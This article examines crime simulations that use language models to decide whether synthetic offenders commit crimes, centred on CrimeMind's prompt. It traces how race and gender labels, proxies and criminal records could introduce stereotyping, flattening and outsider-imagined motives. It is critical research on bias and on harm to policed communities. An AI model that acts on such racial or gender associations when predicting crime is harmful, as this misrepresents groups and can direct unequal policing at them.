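# Race and gender in crime simulations run with language models: stereotyping, fairness audits and harm to policed communities

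## Background: simulated crime and simulated offenders

Some crime simulations use a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, to decide whether an invented person breaks the law. The person might be a Black man with two thefts on his record, standing on a Chicago block where one police officer is on patrol and a possible victim is walking past. *CrimeMind* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) simulates four American cities by giving cases like this to a language model, which returns a yes or a no with a written reason. The model receives a synthetic offender profile, a list of facts about the offender that includes race, gender, residence and criminal record.

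Criminologists simulated offenders long before they could use language models, and anyone could read their programs to find out whether changing an offender's race or gender would change the outcome. When a language model simulates the offender, no line of the program determines this. If a programmer changes only the words for race and gender, turning a Black man into a White woman, the simulated offender might still commit the robbery or might not.

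### Agent-based models of crime

The older method is agent-based modelling, which simulates many individual agents acting step by step and examines the overall pattern that results. Birks, Groff and Malleson (2025) review the field in *Agent-Based Modeling in Criminology*, using hotspots as their running example. Hotspots are small areas with a large share of a city's recorded crime, which includes only the offences that enter police data. To study why hotspots form, a researcher can place simulated offenders on a street network, let them move around and assess the people they meet, and see where crimes concentrate. The researcher does not program the hotspots in, so any that form result from thousands of separate encounters.

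Simulations appeal to criminologists because they rarely see an offender decide whether to commit a crime. They have to infer those decisions from crime maps, trends and reoffending rates. In a simulation, they can record everything, including the times when an agent almost offended, and rerun the same city with one thing changed.

Many of these models base their rules on routine activity theory, which Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson put forward in 1979. According to the theory, crime needs a motivated offender, a suitable target and no capable guardian in the same place and time. A guardian can be a police officer or a bystander who might step in. Cohen and Felson wanted to explain why crime rose after the Second World War even though employment and education were improving. They argued that people had started spending more time away from home, where offenders could get at them. The theory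 assumes a supply of motivated offenders, so a modeller who wants to specify which people are motivated needs another source.

Groff (2007), in *Simulation for Theory Testing and Experimentation*, turned the theory into a program about street robbery in Seattle. A thousand civilians and 200 police officers wander at random among the city's 16,035 street intersections, one intersection a minute, for a simulated year. One civilian in five, picked at random, has what Groff calls criminal propensity. When such an agent meets others at an intersection, the rules run as follows. If a police officer is there, no robbery happens. Otherwise the program counts the possible guardians, which is everyone present minus two (the offender and the target), and adds a random number between −2 and 2 because offenders misjudge who would intervene. It then scores the target as

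S = (W_T − W_A) + P_S

where W_T is the target's wealth, W_A is the offender's own wealth and P_S is a random number between −1 and 1. The offender has to see the target as at least as rich as himself, or there is nothing to gain. A robbery moves one unit of wealth, and the robber then waits at least an hour before the next.

Groff ran the simulation with civilians spending an average of 30% of their time away from home, then raised that average in steps of 10 percentage points to 70%, keeping the numbers of offenders and targets fixed. Robberies increased as people went out more, as Cohen and Felson's theory predicts. Earlier studies using surveys and official statistics had given the theory only patchy support, partly because they had no data on individuals meeting in particular places. Groff cautions that an artificial society can show that a theory is plausible but cannot replace an empirical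 test.

The other big use of crime simulations is to test police tactics. Field experiments show that sending officers to hot spots cuts crime there, but they compare hot spots within one city and so cannot isolate the effect on the city as a whole. David Weisburd and colleagues addressed that problem in a 2017 study, republished as *Can Hot Spots Policing Reduce Crime In Urban Areas?* (2026). They simulated a borough with no police, with random patrol, and with hot spots policing at two levels of resources. Hot spots policing reduced robbery across the borough more than random patrol did. Other modellers have compared ways of disrupting drug markets. In one such model, which Birks and colleagues describe, patrols that worked with outreach workers did best.

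Researchers still build rule-based models. *A Digital Shadow for Modeling, Studying and Preventing Urban Crime* (2025) presents one for Málaga, Spain. Its developers calibrated the model on more than 300,000 complaints and offer it to law enforcement agencies and researchers.

Birks and colleagues accept the common complaint that models are "simply collections of assumptions". This is not much of a problem when testing a theory, since the purpose is to lay out the assumptions and see what follows from them. It matters more when someone wants to choose between two policies, because the forecast is only as good as the assumptions behind it. Quite different sets of rules can also produce the same crime map, a problem modellers call equifinality. If a model produces realistic hotspots, its rules are sufficient to produce them, but real offenders may follow different ones. Birks and colleagues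 also share other modellers' worry that outsiders find simulations too alluring and mistake them for copies of reality.

### Language models in place of rules

Writing the rules for simulated offenders is hard. A programmer has to specify exactly when an offender backs off, or how quickly he learns his way around a district, and Birks and colleagues point out that even well-supported theories of crime are often too vague to turn into code. A language model avoids this problem because it will produce an answer for any offender and any street, whether or not criminology has one.

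Simulations usually use persona prompting, which means telling a language model to answer or act as a person with stated attributes. The modeller writes a prompt that describes the person and the situation. The model continues this text by computing probabilities for what comes next, and the simulation treats the output as the person's choice. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Law in Silico* why this might work. Training gives the model a rough statistical picture of how people in general behave, and the profile narrows that picture to one kind of individual. In symbols, the simulation draws from P(choice | profile, situation). The weakness is that these probabilities reflect what people have written about, say, unemployed nineteen-year-olds, and only indirectly what unemployed nineteen-year-olds do.

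Zeng and colleagues instead cast the language model as a criminologist who predicts what the offender will do. This is not strictly persona prompting, but the prompt still includes the offender's profile.

Researchers use language models in several kinds of crime simulation. City simulations, like that of Zeng and colleagues, move offenders, residents and police around a real map to reproduce where crime happens. In simulated legal societies, like that of Wang and colleagues, the modellers create people based on national statistics, offer them legal and illegal options, and can add lawmakers and courts. Other researchers start from court judgments. In *Simulation and Green Solution for Urban Crime*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) used a language model to analyse 12,893 criminal judgments from three Chinese megacities and built an agent-based model of crime patterns. They used it to test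 urban renewal schemes, and simulated crime was markedly lower in those that added greenery. Social, economic and built surroundings accounted for less than half of the variation in where outdoor crime occurred (33.3% to 44.5%).

All of these are attempts to model human crime. Other work tests whether an AI system would itself commit crimes. For example, *VirtualCrime* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model a criminal goal and measures how the model pursues it.

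### Written rules and learned associations

Groff's civilians have a home, some wealth, a set amount of time outdoors and, in some cases, a criminal propensity, but no race or gender. Race affects a rule-based model only if someone writes a rule for it. If someone added a race label to every agent in Groff's model and changed nothing else, the robberies would be the same, because the decision to rob depends on police presence, two wealth figures, a headcount and some random draws.

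Lum, Swarup and colleagues (2014), in *The contagious nature of imprisonment*, asked why the United States imprisoned Black Americans at more than six times the rate of White Americans in 2011 (3,023 per 100,000 against 478). They modelled imprisonment as an infection that passes between relatives and close friends. If a prisoner has probability p of passing it to a given relative each month, the probability over a sentence of s months is 1 − (1 − p)^s. With p at 1%, this is about 13% for a sentence of 14 months and 16% for one of 17 months, the average sentences for White and Black Americans respectively convicted of drug possession. The "White" and "Black" runs of the model differ only in these sentence lengths, with identical family ties, friendships and monthly probabilities. The three extra months were enough to reproduce the gap in imprisonment, because each new prisoner exposes more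 relatives and the small difference compounds.

Lum and colleagues say they are not claiming that prison is contagious or that sentencing is the only cause of the gap. Their model is open to dispute, but its assumptions about race and gender are explicit. It represents race through one pair of sentence distributions and gender through a table of probabilities, in which an imprisoned woman transmits imprisonment to a brother with probability 0.033 a month and to a sister with probability 0.008. Anyone who thinks a number is wrong can replace it and run the model again.

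A language model has no such table. Its decision depends on the whole prompt, and any word in it can shift the probabilities. If crime reporting, fiction and online argument have tied "Black" and "male" to robbery often enough, the model can act on that association even though nobody specified it and the people running the simulation may never have thought about it. The association becomes a stereotype when it leads the model to ascribe a trait or behaviour to a person because of their group, beyond what sound evidence about the group supports. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) makes the general point, without reference to crime, that researchers can inspect how a rule-based agent decides but should not treat language-model agents as "transparent replacements for symbolic rules".

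The language model in a crime simulation can explain each decision, but the explanation is more text from the same model and may leave out race even where race changed the answer. *From Survey Personas to LLM Agents* (2026), which simulates how opinions on transport policy shift, does not treat its agents' individual explanations as objective evidence and looks only at patterns across many agents.

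A rule-based model can also pick up race through a proxy, an attribute that carries information about race or gender without naming it. In a segregated city, a rule that makes people from certain addresses more likely to offend is partly a rule about race, whatever its author intended. Modellers now also use language models to help design agents and draft rules, and *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* (2025) lists the risk that these drafts may subtly assign characteristics to agents by gender or ethnicity. In both cases, though, the rule is written down, so a reviewer can find it.

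A language model can act on such associations, but this does not show that it does so in any particular crime simulation, or by how much. Researchers who simulate societies have mostly written warnings about this. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) reports criticism that language-model agents may inherit and amplify social biases from their training data, and *From Survey Personas to LLM Agents* raises the same risk about its own results. Neither warning is based on a measurement of simulated offenders, which would require changing the label and counting what happens.

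### Two kinds of harm

If the label does shift the answers, so that simulated Black men rob people more often than simulated White men with otherwise identical profiles, two kinds of harm could follow.

Representational harm is harm done by depicting a group as inferior or dangerous. A simulation could cause this harm as soon as someone publishes its output, even if nobody acts on it. The output might be thousands of short stories in which Black men choose robbery, each with a reason given, presented as a scientific result.

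Allocative harm comes from distributing burdens or benefits unfairly, such as police stops. A simulation leads to this harm only if somebody acts on its results. For example, a police department might send extra patrols to the blocks where simulated robberies cluster, and the people who live there would then face more stops. This could happen without the department ever seeing an offender's profile. A finished crime map shows counts by area but not the race of the simulated offenders, so an officer looking at it couldn't tell that a racial label had moved the hotspot.

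## How race and gender enter a simulated offender's decision

Zeng and colleagues published the template for the prompt that their simulator, CrimeMind, sends to the language model for each offender. Readers can use it to trace race and gender from the census figures, through the prompt, to the model's yes-or-no answer.

### Filling a city with agents

CrimeMind divides a city into census block groups, small statistical areas that usually hold 600 to 3,000 people. For each one, Zeng and colleagues collected 2019 figures on racial composition, gender ratio, household income and population density. They used these figures to describe the block group and to create the profiles of residents and offenders. If 90% of a block group's residents are Black, about nine in ten of the agents who live there should be Black.

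Local gender ratios are close to even, so if offenders' profiles follow them as residents' profiles do, about half the simulated offenders are women. But most people arrested in the United States are men. The simulation can then produce a realistic balance of male and female crime only if the model answers "no" to committing a crime more often when the profile includes the word "female".

The description of each place also draws on Google Street View photographs. One model scored how safe the streets looked, and another wrote a short summary of their appearance, with phrases such as "dim lighting" or "visible neglect". At first the scores correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.42). Zeng and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite the scoring instructions until the correlation reached 0.79.

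Each run simulates Chicago, New York, Dallas or Los Angeles over 50 steps, with 4,000 citizens, 1,000 potential offenders and 500 police officers. The proportion of offenders, one in five, is based on FBI testimony to a Senate committee in 1996. Citizens and offenders follow a conventional movement rule, sometimes trying somewhere new and otherwise returning to places they know. The language model decides only whether each offender commits a crime, which takes at least 50,000 decisions per run.

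Zeng and colleagues write each decision as a function, given here without the subscripts for offender and time:

D = f(φ(g), N, h)

D is 1 if the offender commits a crime at that step and 0 otherwise. The block group where he is standing is g, and φ(g) is the information about it. N is the set of nearby agents, both possible victims and police. The offender's internal state, such as his memory and motivation, is h. In a rule-based model, f is a written rule like Groff's. In CrimeMind, f is the language model reading a prompt, so the formula lists the inputs but doesn't specify how much each one counts.

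A rule-based simulation of street violence in Hampton, Virginia, shows the difference. Gong, Gu and Dai, in *Predicting the Risks of Street Violent Crimes Using Agent-Based Modeling* (2021), give each person on a police list of high-risk people a score for every simulated minute:

R = Σᵢ wᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ

Here xᵢⱼ is the value of factor j in category i, wᵢⱼ is the weight of that factor within its category, and wᵢ is the weight of the category. The final score takes 80% from R and 20% from the person's average over the previous day. The 38 factors include the number of police nearby, poverty in the area, gang membership and an estimate of the person's aggressiveness, but not the person's race, so changing someone's race would not change the result of the 2021 formula, as in Groff's model. *Applying Artificial Intelligence to Person-Based Policing Practices, 2019-2023* (Dai, 2024) describes the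 project's published data, which do include race and sex. CrimeMind's prompt includes race but gives it no weight, so its effect could range from none to large.

### The prompt, step by step

The prompt opens with the criminologist role, which Zeng and colleagues hoped would discourage the model from imitating unethical behaviour. It also describes the offender as "an agent very likely to commit a crime", which is a strong hint given before any facts about the person. It then names the city, its mayor and the mayor's party, and describes the city's strategy on law enforcement and social programmes, before setting out five numbered steps.

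Step 1, on motivation, lists the offender's gender, race, residence, past movements, criminal record and current location. According to the paper's main text, motivation draws on "socio-economic attributes", but the printed prompt does not include the offender's income, job or age. The model must still compare the profile with theories of motivation, including strain theory, which attributes crime to the pressure on people who cannot reach goals such as money by legal means. Applying strain theory to a particular offender requires information about whether he is short of money, which Step 1 does not provide.

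Step 2 presents the possible victims. The template has only a placeholder here, so the details given about each victim are unknown. They probably include race and gender, because Zeng and colleagues write that a target's vulnerability depends partly on demographic attributes.

Step 3 covers guardianship and the surroundings, giving the number of police officers, the street summary, the safety score, the number of shops and other facilities, the population, the average income, the poverty ratio and the housing value. Two of these items return to motivation. The one on income mentions "wealth disparity that might motivate crime", and the one on poverty raises the possibility of "economic desperation". But both figures describe the block group where the offender is standing, which may not be where he lives, so a well-off man passing through a poor area gets the same numbers as a poor resident.

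In Steps 4 and 5 the model weighs everything and returns a structured answer with true or false, the victim's ID if true, and a written reason, in that order. Language models write from left to right and the prompt forbids any other text, so a model that follows the format commits to true or false before it writes the reason. Some newer models can reason in text before they answer, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which produced the main results, has no separate stage for this.

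### What the model has to guess

Race and gender are the only personal facts in Step 1 besides where the offender has been and what he has done. The model could ignore the missing income, job and age, or infer them from what it has learned about, say, Black men in Chicago.

Language models often fill such gaps. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about a person and had them write a dating profile, describe the person's apartment and do four similar tasks. Between 35% and 49% of the models' claims about the person went beyond what the facts supported. The rate was 48.7% for Qwen3-8B and 45.1% for GPT-4o-mini, both of which Zeng and colleagues used to run CrimeMind.

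Most of these claims were inventions with no basis at all. Inventions made up 31.1% of all claims on average, and stereotypes made up 10.5%. A model may therefore fill a gap without drawing on the person's group. The tasks also left more room for invention than a yes-or-no question about a crime, and the rate ranged from 27% to 59% depending on how open-ended the task was.

*Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) examined workers that four language models invented for 41 occupations. The models tended to give each occupation a typical gender, and three of the four also tended to give it a typical race. Those models were given a job and supplied a race, but CrimeMind's prompt could lead a model to infer a low-paid job or unemployment from a person's race, and then a motive for robbery. Zeng and colleagues do not report testing whether their model does this.

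The profiles in *Law in Silico*, by Wang and colleagues, state age, gender, education, employment, income, drug use and gang involvement, but not race. Gender affects some of the other entries through published multipliers. A simulated man is 1.3 times as likely to use drugs as a woman in the same age group and 1.5 times as likely to have gang exposure, and an employed man's typical income is 1.2 times that of a woman with the same education.

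These multipliers let a reader partly separate the effect of the word "male" from the effect of the facts that go with it. In one of the simulated countries, 1.39% of men and 0.82% of women chose to steal, a ratio of about 1.7. Only drug users stole, so the difference in drug use accounts for a factor of 1.3. The rest could come from the word "male", from gang exposure or from chance, since there were only about a hundred thefts. A reader can't make this rough calculation for race in CrimeMind from the published prompt, because the prompt omits the facts that might go with race.

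### Three routes to the answer

Race and gender enter the decision most directly through the words for them in Step 1. If two simulated offenders are identical except that one is labeled Black and the other White, any difference between the model's answers for them, beyond random variation, comes from that label.

Because CrimeMind draws profiles from local demographics, any effect of the race label on decisions also changes where simulated crime occurs. Suppose 20% of Black offenders and 15% of White offenders with the same profile decide to commit a crime. Take two block groups with 100 decisions each, one with 90% Black and 10% White offenders and the other with the reverse. The first has 19.5 expected crimes, 26% more than the 15.5 in the second, though the two places are otherwise alike. These rates are invented, and the example simplifies by assuming that people offend where they live.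 CrimeMind's offenders do tend to offend closer to home than those in the rule-based models.

Race and gender labels can also have little effect. *Can We Entrust Justice to AI?* (2026) tested how details about the people in a case affect models' reasoning in criminal investigations. The models' reasoning stayed fairly stable when given race and gender, but information about hostile relationships disrupted it much more. Investigating a crime is a different task from predicting one, but this result is a reason not to assume that the race line in CrimeMind's prompt affects its output.

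Race and gender can also enter the decision through the people and places around the offender. If the prompt gives victims' race and gender, the model might treat a woman as an easier target than a man, or respond to the combination of a Black offender and a White victim. The data on each place include the racial composition of its block group. Step 3 does not list this, but it still affects who is likely to be nearby, because the citizens' profiles come from the same figures. The street summaries and safety scores could also carry racial information if the vision model rates the appearance of streets in Black neighbourhoods lower than human raters would.

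Proxies such as a home address are the third route. In *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?*, Nguyen and Lin (2026) had seven language models, including Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o-mini, rate from 1 to 10 how safe it is to walk alone at night in 186 neighbourhoods of Chicago and Los Angeles. Some prompts gave the neighbourhood's name and others only its coordinates.

In Los Angeles, all seven models rated neighbourhoods with more Hispanic residents as less safe after Nguyen and Lin controlled for violent crime and income. GPT-4o-mini rated a neighbourhood that was 78% Hispanic 1.14 points lower than one that was 11% Hispanic with equal crime and income. The effect was smaller for Qwen2.5-7B. In Chicago, the names had a similar effect in areas with more Black residents, but percent Black and violent crime are so closely correlated there (0.75) that Nguyen and Lin could not tell whether the models responded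 to race beyond crime.

Nguyen and Lin found that GPT-4o-mini still penalised Hispanic neighbourhoods in Los Angeles in its safety ratings when the true crime figures were printed next to each neighbourhood's name. Deleting the names would remove the penalty, but it would also make the ratings less accurate, because the names carry real information about crime. The model was rating safety for walkers, not simulating crime or making predictions about an offender who lives in the neighbourhood.

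How far the finding applies to CrimeMind depends on how its prompt writes an address, which Zeng and colleagues do not specify. Their paper identifies one Chicago block group only as 170318439005. If the residence line contains a number like that, it may have little effect on the model's output. Qwen2.5-7B's ratings varied across Chicago by a standard deviation of only 0.03 points when the prompt gave coordinates alone, compared with 0.61 when it included names. A neighbourhood name in the residence line would be a much stronger proxy.

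Removing the line that states an offender's race would leave proxies such as income in place. *Stereotypically Yours* (2026), a comparison of how models portray AI companions of different races, found almost no racial difference in aggression in one model, GPT-5-nano. Apart from age, income was the largest predictor of aggression in that model. In a crime simulation run on such a model, a paired test that changed only race might find no difference, while neighbourhood poverty still raised simulated crime in mostly Black areas.

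### Records and starting positions

The criminal record could also be a proxy for race, but Zeng and colleagues do not explain how they assign records. Records assigned at random would carry no information about race, while records based on arrest statistics would reproduce any racial difference in whom the police arrest. The simulation may also add crimes to an offender's record during the run, which would fit the paper's remark that motivation depends partly on an offender's earlier successes and failures.

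In that case, a small effect of the label would build up. An offender with a 2% chance of committing a crime at each step has a 64% chance of committing at least one in 50 steps. At 3% per step, the chance is 78%. These figures are also invented, but they show how a difference caused by the race line can end up in the criminal record, where it looks like a fact about the person's conduct.

Zeng and colleagues are equally brief about where offenders live. They write that agents are "proportionally distributed across the CBGs" (census block groups), but do not state in proportion to what. If it is population, a mostly Black block group and a mostly White one of the same size start with about the same number of offenders. If it is recorded crime, the block groups where police record the most crime start with the most offenders, so some of the racial pattern in the records is in the simulation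 before the language model makes its first decision.

### One offender, traced through the prompt

The example below is again the Black man with two thefts on his record, standing on a Chicago block. The details are invented, but the entries follow the printed prompt.

| Entry in the prompt | This offender | Where race could alter the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | "Very likely to commit a crime"; Chicago, its mayor and strategy | Nowhere directly, since every offender in the city gets the same text |
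| Gender and race | Male, Black | The model may add poverty, unemployment or aggression that the profile does not mention |
| Residence | A block group on the South Side | The address is a proxy for race, and a strong one if it includes a neighbourhood name |
| Past movements | Three South Side block groups, then one on the North Side | In a segregated city, the places he visits also hint at his race |
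| Criminal record | Two thefts | The record may reflect unequal policing, and the model may see a pattern in a Black man's thefts and bad luck in a White man's |
| Current location | A mostly White block group | The model may treat a Black man as out of place there |
| Possible victim | A woman walking alone | If the prompt gives her race, the model may respond to the pairing |
| Police | One officer | The model may assume that an officer watches a Black man more closely, which would make a crime less likely |
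| Surroundings | Safety score 0.6, poverty ratio 0.12 | The vision model may have scored the street partly by signs of who lives there |
| Answer | True or false, then a reason | The reason may leave out race even if race changed the answer |

A simulated offender's race could also make a model less likely to predict a crime. The model could have learned to associate Black men with close police attention, which would lead it to predict that a Black man walks on without offending. Across thousands of decisions, effects in opposite directions could partly cancel out, or one could dominate in some neighbourhoods and the other elsewhere.

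Changing "Black" to "White" in only the second row isolates the effect of the label, because the man keeps the same South Side address, movements and record, and so all the same proxies for race. A White offender drawn from Chicago's population would probably have a different address and past movements, so the change in the answer would combine the effects of the label and the proxies.

### How accurate the simulation is

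Zeng and colleagues judge CrimeMind mainly by how well it finds hotspots. They treat the 20% of block groups with the most recorded crime as the real hotspots and compare them with the same number of block groups with the most simulated crime. The hit rate is the share of real hotspots that appear in the simulated set. In a city with 1,000 block groups, 200 would be real hotspots, and a hit rate of 0.5 would mean the simulation found 100 of them.

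In Chicago, CrimeMind's hit rate was 0.5221, and the best rule-based model's was 0.4217. At those rates, in the city of 1,000 block groups, CrimeMind would find about 104 hotspots and the rule-based model about 84. Malleson, Heppenstall and See designed the rule-based model for residential burglary (*Crime reduction through simulation*, 2010). Zeng and colleagues don't mention limiting the crimes they count to burglary, so the comparison may have put that model at a disadvantage.

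Picking a fifth of the block groups at random would give a hit rate of about 0.20. A version of the simulation in which agents decide at random scored 0.2851, presumably because where agents live and move already helps predict where crime occurs. The language model's contribution is therefore smaller than the score of 0.5221 might suggest, though still large.

CrimeMind also had the best hit rate in the other three cities, with 0.4749 in Dallas, 0.4053 in Los Angeles and 0.3776 in New York. Zeng and colleagues write that it beat every rival on every measure, but in Chicago a rule-based model derived from Weisburd's work on hot spots policing did better on the distance between the simulated and recorded distributions of crime. The rule-based model scored 0.0774 and CrimeMind scored 0.0838, where lower is better.

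The choice of language model also affects the results. Zeng and colleagues repeated the Chicago simulation with seven other models, and the hit rate ranged from 0.4589 with GPT-4.1-nano to 0.5605 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, as do the two that Wang and colleagues used for their crime rates. The race line might affect a newer model's output quite differently. In *Stereotypically Yours*, the models' outputs were very similar on how gender and income shape a person's character but differed considerably on race.

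## What a race or gender label does to the person a model simulates

People usually worry that a race label will make a simulated Black man more likely to rob someone. The label can also make simulated Black men too similar to one another, or give them the motives that outsiders imagine they have. These effects can occur together and push the simulated crime rate in different directions. Sometimes the label has no effect, because another attribute in the profile overrides it.

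Most of the evidence comes from simulated survey respondents. Thousands of real people have stated their race and gender and answered the same questions, so researchers can compare a simulated Black woman's answers with those of real Black women. Criminologists have less complete data on how people decide whether to rob someone.

### Stereotyping

Suppose that, among men with the same criminal record, income and address, 3% of Black men and 3% of White men commit a robbery in a given year. If 3% of the White men and 6% of the Black men in a simulation commit one, the simulation has stereotyped the Black men.

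Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, measured how strongly group membership predicts the answers of real and simulated people. They gave four models the demographic profiles of respondents to the General Social Survey in the United States and the World Values Survey in 63 countries, and had the models predict each person's answers. For each question they computed η² (eta squared), the share of the variation in answers that group membership explains. It is 0 if knowing someone's group tells you nothing about the answer and 1 if the group determines it. Their stereotyping index is

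Δη² = η²(model) − η²(people)

and it was positive for essentially every model on both surveys. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation among simulated Americans.

The problem persisted in larger models. When asked for probabilities on the US survey, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a median index of 0.104, against 0.059 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. None of the four models predicted individuals' answers better than a lookup table that returns the most common answer among people with the same demographics. The best model tied with the table on the US survey, at 59% correct, and all four were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table on the World Values Survey.

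A high η² does not always mean that a model has moved groups apart. For two groups of equal size whose average answers differ by d,

η² = (d²/4) / (d²/4 + σ²)

where σ² is the variance within each group. With d = 1 and σ² = 1, η² is 0.2. If the spread within each group halves, so that σ² = 0.25, η² rises to 0.5 although the averages have not moved. Part of the index could therefore come from members of each group becoming more alike. But Chen and colleagues also measured the gaps directly, and with Sonnet 4.6 the typical gap between the highest and lowest group on the US survey was 2.3 times the real one. The groups had moved apart as well.

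Their most extreme examples concern politics and country, and race labels seem to have a different effect. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, had eight models simulate answers to 15 waves of a Pew Research Center survey panel in the US. For each label, they measured the share of the group who would have to change their answer for the group to match the whole population. For gender, the average was 3.9% among real people and 7.4% with GPT-4o-mini, so the model nearly doubled the effect. For race, the average was 8.0% in both.

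That average hides errors in particular cases. On a question about job worries, 23% of real Hispanic respondents would have had to change their answers to match the population, while GPT-4o-mini's simulated Hispanic respondents answered exactly like its simulated population. A label can also shift answers by the right amount but in the wrong direction.

### Flattening

Flattening makes members of a group more alike in a simulation than they are in reality. For example, if 100 young men in one neighbourhood commit 100 thefts a year between them, five of the men might commit all the thefts in reality, while in a flattened simulation each man might steal once. The simulation would have the correct total, and perhaps the correct crime map, but it would wrongly show 95 men as thieves.

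Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 identities, including Black women and White men. They had the models speak from the perspective of each identity and collected 100 free-text answers per question. On nearly every measure, the models' answers varied less than those of real members of the group. When they sorted the answers into five categories, those from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 typically fell into only three.

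They attribute this to training, which rewards a model for producing the most likely continuation and so favours a group's typical answer over its unusual ones. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes outputs more random, did not solve the problem. At a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4 wrote nonsense, and its answers still varied less than people's on three of the four measures.

Rennard and Xypolopoulos found the reverse on the Pew surveys, where simulated answers were slightly more spread out within groups than real ones. But Wang and colleagues sampled one answer at a time, whereas the Pew study mostly had the model distribute 1,000 hypothetical people across the answer options at once. A model may reproduce a group's disagreement when asked about the whole group and still give the typical answer each time it plays one member. CrimeMind asks about one offender at a time, so flattening is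 the greater risk there. The findings from Wang and colleagues may not carry over fully, however, because they tested models from 2023 that wrote paragraphs rather than making yes-or-no decisions.

### Speaking as outsiders imagine a group

A simulated Black teenager might leave an unattended phone alone and say he is afraid of the police, because that is what people who are not Black teenagers expect him to think. Real teenagers in his position might more often mention their mother, or say they didn't want the phone. The simulation could therefore predict the decision correctly but give a motive based on outsiders' guesses.

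Wang and colleagues trace this effect to the models' training text. People rarely state their own race or gender when they write, so text that names a group may well come from an outsider. To test for the effect, the researchers asked some people to answer as themselves and others to answer as they imagined a member of another group would, then checked which set the model's answers resembled more.

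When models were asked what it is like to live in American society with a given identity, the White people they simulated sounded more like outsiders' imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons (six measures for each of four models). Simulated non-binary people did so in 16 of 24, while Black personas showed no such consistent pattern. The researchers suggest that White people seldom mention being White, leaving others to discuss it. Replacing the label "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre usually brought the answers closer to those of real Black participants, but a gap remained.

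The effect could be stronger for offenders than for any racial group, since journalists, lawyers and novelists write far more about robbery than robbers do. None of these studies tested this. CrimeMind differs because its prompt itself calls for an outsider's view by casting the model as a criminologist.

### Dropping one identity when several are combined

When a model simulates a Black woman, only her race label or only her gender label might affect how often she robs people. She might do so at the rate the model produces for Black people, or at the rate it produces for women.

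Rennard and Xypolopoulos found a way to detect this through the models' mistakes. Each label produces characteristic errors. When a model simulates women it might overstate how many are very worried about crime, and when it simulates Black people it might understate how many are not worried at all. If both labels count, simulated Black women should show both errors. Writing e for the difference between simulated and real answers, the two possibilities are

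e(Black woman) ≈ e(Black) + e(woman), if the model uses both labels

e(Black woman) ≈ e(Black) or e(woman), if it uses only one

The error from a single label was the better match in 75% to 82% of comparisons, depending on the model. Random noise also favours the single label, so these percentages don't directly measure how often models dropped a label. The researchers calculated that GPT-4o-mini would have scored 40.3% if it always combined the two labels and 84.3% if it always dropped one. It actually scored 78.4%, about 87% of the way from always combining to always dropping. Among real people, both identities had nearly their full effect.

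The labels that models kept had little to do with how much each label influenced real answers. Relative to that influence, models kept race 9.5 percentage points too rarely and gender 12.5 points too often. GPT-4o-mini kept the minority labels "Black", "Hispanic" and "Asian" 19 to 23 points too rarely and "White" 16 points too often.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the newest models in the study, scored 79.1% and 77.8%. Telling a model to combine the identities did not help either. The researchers could examine two open models before and after fine-tuning, and the neglect of race was there before, so it probably comes from the original training text.

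Synthetic offender profiles contain more than two labels, and in the Pew study a third identity added almost nothing. Race might therefore have a large effect on a simulated offender when it is the only label in the profile, but hardly any when the profile also includes age, income and a criminal record. The surveys contained no criminal records, though, and a model might give a record far more weight than any demographic label.

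### The people models invent

Some simulations leave the model to choose an offender's race and gender. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five models 826 completed personality questionnaires and had them generate a persona to fit each one. Three models generated no Black personas, and the share was below 1% in the other two. GPT-4o's personas were 99% White, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's were 62% White and 35% Asian.

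The researchers then changed the questionnaires to give the highest possible score for psychoticism, a trait that psychologists associate with aggression and antisocial behaviour. The share of non-binary people rose from 29% to 89% with GPT-4o and from 3% to 97% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Amidei and colleagues know of no research linking high psychoticism to being non-binary or LGBTQ+, and they warn that the models may be treating these groups as pathological. The other three models showed no such increase. Llama 3.1-70B, for instance, went from 78% to 94% men.

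Almost no Black people appeared among the antisocial personas either. This is weak evidence against a stereotype, because the experiment runs from trait to group, while a crime simulation runs from group to behaviour. By Bayes' rule,

P(Black | antisocial) ∝ P(antisocial | Black) × P(Black)

If a model rarely invents Black people, almost none of the antisocial people it invents will be Black, even if it strongly associates being Black with antisocial behaviour. GPT-4o's share of Black personas rose about sixfold, from 0.05% to 0.29%, but 0.29% is only about two of 826 personas.

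CrimeMind and *Law in Silico* avoid an all-White population by drawing their profiles from official statistics. A developer who let the model generate the profiles instead would probably get a simulated Chicago with almost no Black residents.

### Evidence that labels change little

Two studies of street images reached opposite conclusions about gender. In *Urban Safety Perception Through the Lens of Large Multimodal Models*, Beneduce, Lepri and Luca (2025) had Llava 1.6 7B, a model that reads images, judge whether street scenes from 56 cities were safe or unsafe. It judged 48.8% of them unsafe when playing a woman, 36.9% when playing a man and 65.8% when playing an elderly person. When it played people from different countries, the share ranged from 19.7% for Singapore to 40.2% for Botswana. With no persona, the model's judgments were closest to those it gave as a man or as a middle-aged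 person.

da Silva, Minetto and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Behavior, Limited Variation*, built 24 personas from every combination of two genders, two income levels, two political leanings and three personalities. They ran 50 copies of each on 50 city images with another model, Qwen3-VL 8B, which rated each scene from −2 (negative) to +2 (positive). Men and women both averaged −0.18. Income had the largest effect, with averages of −0.32 for low-income personas and −0.04 for high-income ones, and even that was small in practical terms. The model agreed with human raters at least as well when it had no persona at all.

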